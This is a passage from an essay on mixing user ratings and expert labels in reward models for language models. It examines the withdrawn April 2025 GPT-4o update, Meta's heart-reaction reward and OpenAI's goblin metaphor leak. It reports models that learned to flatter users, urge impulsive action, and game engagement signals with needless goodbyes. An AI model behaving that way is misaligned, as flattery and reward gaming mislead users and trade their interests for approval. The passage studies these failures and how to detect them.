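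A language model applied the four criteria, using the experts' reference answers. When other models repeated the work, the winner stayed the same in 91.7 percent of the pairs and reversed in 1.2 percent. No lawyer checked the labels. Franzone and colleagues tested only whether the models picked the better answer, not whether they wrote better ones.

### One kind of feedback after another

A developer can avoid combining scores by training on one kind of feedback and then another. Anthropic trained an assistant to be helpful before training it to be harmless, and Nvidia trained its best reward model first on ratings and then on choices.

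When reinforcement learning includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, however, training in sequence is a weighted sum in disguise. Suppose the first stage uses the pharmacists' reward with a penalty of weight β₁, and the second starts from the resulting model and uses the users' reward with a penalty of weight β₂. If each stage runs to its optimum, the final model writes answer *y* with a probability proportional to

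$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\left(\frac{r_e(x, y)}{\beta_1} + \frac{r_u(x, y)}{\beta_2}\right)$$

The weights are 1/β₁ and 1/β₂, and the order of the stages makes no difference. In the earlier example, pharmacists' choices put B ahead by 2.94 and users' choices put A ahead by 0.41. With equal penalties, training favours B. If the second penalty is less than about a seventh of the first, training favours A, reversing the preference from the pharmacists' stage.

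In practice, training stops before it reaches the optimum, so the order of the stages matters, and the last stage can erase part of what the model learned in an earlier one. The developer should therefore repeat the pharmacists' test after the stage that trains on users' feedback.

### One reward model for every kind of label

A single reward model can also learn from all the labels if each is tagged with its kind. It then gives a score *r*(*x*, *y*, *k*), where *k* might be "user's preference" or "pharmacist's verdict on the dose". DeepMind's Sparrow used a similar design, with the rule in question as an input. The model can then use what it has learned about language from the 900 users to learn from the 100 pharmacists' labels, without the two kinds of label contradicting each other.

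The developer still has to combine the scores for different tags, using one of the methods above. If expert labels are rare, the reward model can also do well in training while making little use of the tag, and then predict that pharmacists like whatever users like. Comparing the model's user and pharmacist scores on answers such as A would reveal this problem.

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a related leak in the language model itself. OpenAI rewarded a playful personality called "Nerdy", which users could select, and the reward happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, and that setting produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. During training, though, such mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions.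 OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as examples for later training, which reinforced the habit. A developer who rewards warmth only in casual conversations therefore can't assume that the model won't also become warmer in medical ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in mixing user feedback with other signals is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew after a few days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's account. OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

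Before release, the combined model generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at random and compares the results, also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model based on the evaluations and the A/B test, despite the testers' impressions.

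The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The sequence of events is well established because OpenAI was describing its own decisions, but the cause is less certain. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It reports no results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested this directly. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad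 effect.

The explanation is plausible, because a small change in weights can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal puts an honest answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and the thumbs signal puts the flattering answer 3 points ahead. (These figures are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.) If the thumbs signal carries 20 percent of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.2. If it carries 30 percent, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Several changes that each pass a test could together put the flattering answer ahead.

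Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it was too easy to exploit. He adds that reinforcement learning with several rewards will always optimize for the simplest one. That is too strong, since the outcome also depends on how the rewards are weighted, but a reward model for thumbs probably is easier to exploit than one for correctness. He also cites a suggestion by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that it matters whether the person judging an answer also wrote the prompt. People who click a thumb nearly always wrote the prompt, so they are the people a chatbot can flatter.

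The A/B test was a weak safeguard for another reason. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people use the product. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it has improved. The expert testers were the only check described in the account that was both independent of users' approval and sensitive to the model's manner. OpenAI had fewer of their judgments and no numerical measure of them.

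OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It was adding tests for sycophancy, planned a trial phase for volunteers and promised to give testers' impressions more weight. These changes all concern testing and release, and OpenAI didn't say in its account whether it had kept the thumbs signal or changed its weight.

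### What laboratories have reported since

According to PCWPlus.hu's *Egy korszak véget ér* ("An era comes to an end"), a Hungarian news report from October 2026, GPT-4o gave sycophantic answers in 14.5 percent of OpenAI's targeted tests, and GPT-5 did so in under 6 percent. In actual use, excessive agreement fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for subscribers. These figures suggest that OpenAI made real progress, but they don't show whether a different mix of rewards produced it.

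Meta has been more specific about how it mixes kinds of feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to an answer with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. Meta chose this signal partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later. The researchers gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and trained three versions, with weights on hearts of 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

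| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Average helpfulness score | Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight said goodbye in every turn of some conversations. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

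The version that achieved the 28 percent gain lost 16 percent of its helpfulness score, although the paper's summary describes the gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The drop of 0.25 points is easier to interpret than the percentage, which has no clear meaning because the zero point of a reward model trained on choices is arbitrary. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a drop of that size means that annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56 percent of the time. The 28 percent gain, by comparison, is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

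Meta used each reward model to score answers only to that model's own set of prompts, rather than adding the three scores for each answer. An answer to a prompt from the hearts set could therefore include an unnecessary goodbye without losing points for helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest fixing this with a gate that rewards hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but they did not test it. The hearts model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so the gate would need a separate accuracy score for the painkiller question.

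### Choosing the weights and finding wrong ones

Han and colleagues tried a few weights, looked at the results, and judged that 0.1 struck a healthy balance. This is a sensible way to find out what each weight does. But whether 28 more hearts are worth a less helpful answer is a value judgment, and the engineers who run the experiment have no special authority to make it.

Pharmacists are qualified to judge which doses are dangerous, so they should set the minimum score, and users should choose among the answers that meet it. The company has to decide which qualities get a minimum.

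Any trade-offs that remain are easier for people to judge through examples than as weights. Most pharmacists couldn't say whether users should have 60 or 90 percent of the weight, but they can say which of A, B and D a patient should see. If a panel of pharmacists and patients picks D, the weight on users must lie between 40 and 83 percent. More examples would narrow the range. If no weight fits all the panel's choices, a weighted sum is the wrong method, and the developer probably needs a minimum or a strict order.

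A wrong weight can be hard to see in the total score, because training raises that score whether or not the weights are right. Plotting each signal separately, as Meta did, can help the developer spot one that rises while another falls. Expert labels kept out of training are a further check if they cover the quality at risk. OpenAI had many evaluations in April 2025, but none of them measured sycophancy.

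Some faults do not lower any evaluation score, as happened when ChatGPT began to mention goblins. Users complained about an overfamiliar tone, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked for them to be included in the investigation. OpenAI later took answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin" and compared the scores each reward signal gave them. The Nerdy reward stood out because it scored the answers with the creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined. A developer can run the same check for flattery, length or goodbyes, but only if the reward signals are still separate. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause, so it had to add an instruction telling its coding agent not to mention goblins.
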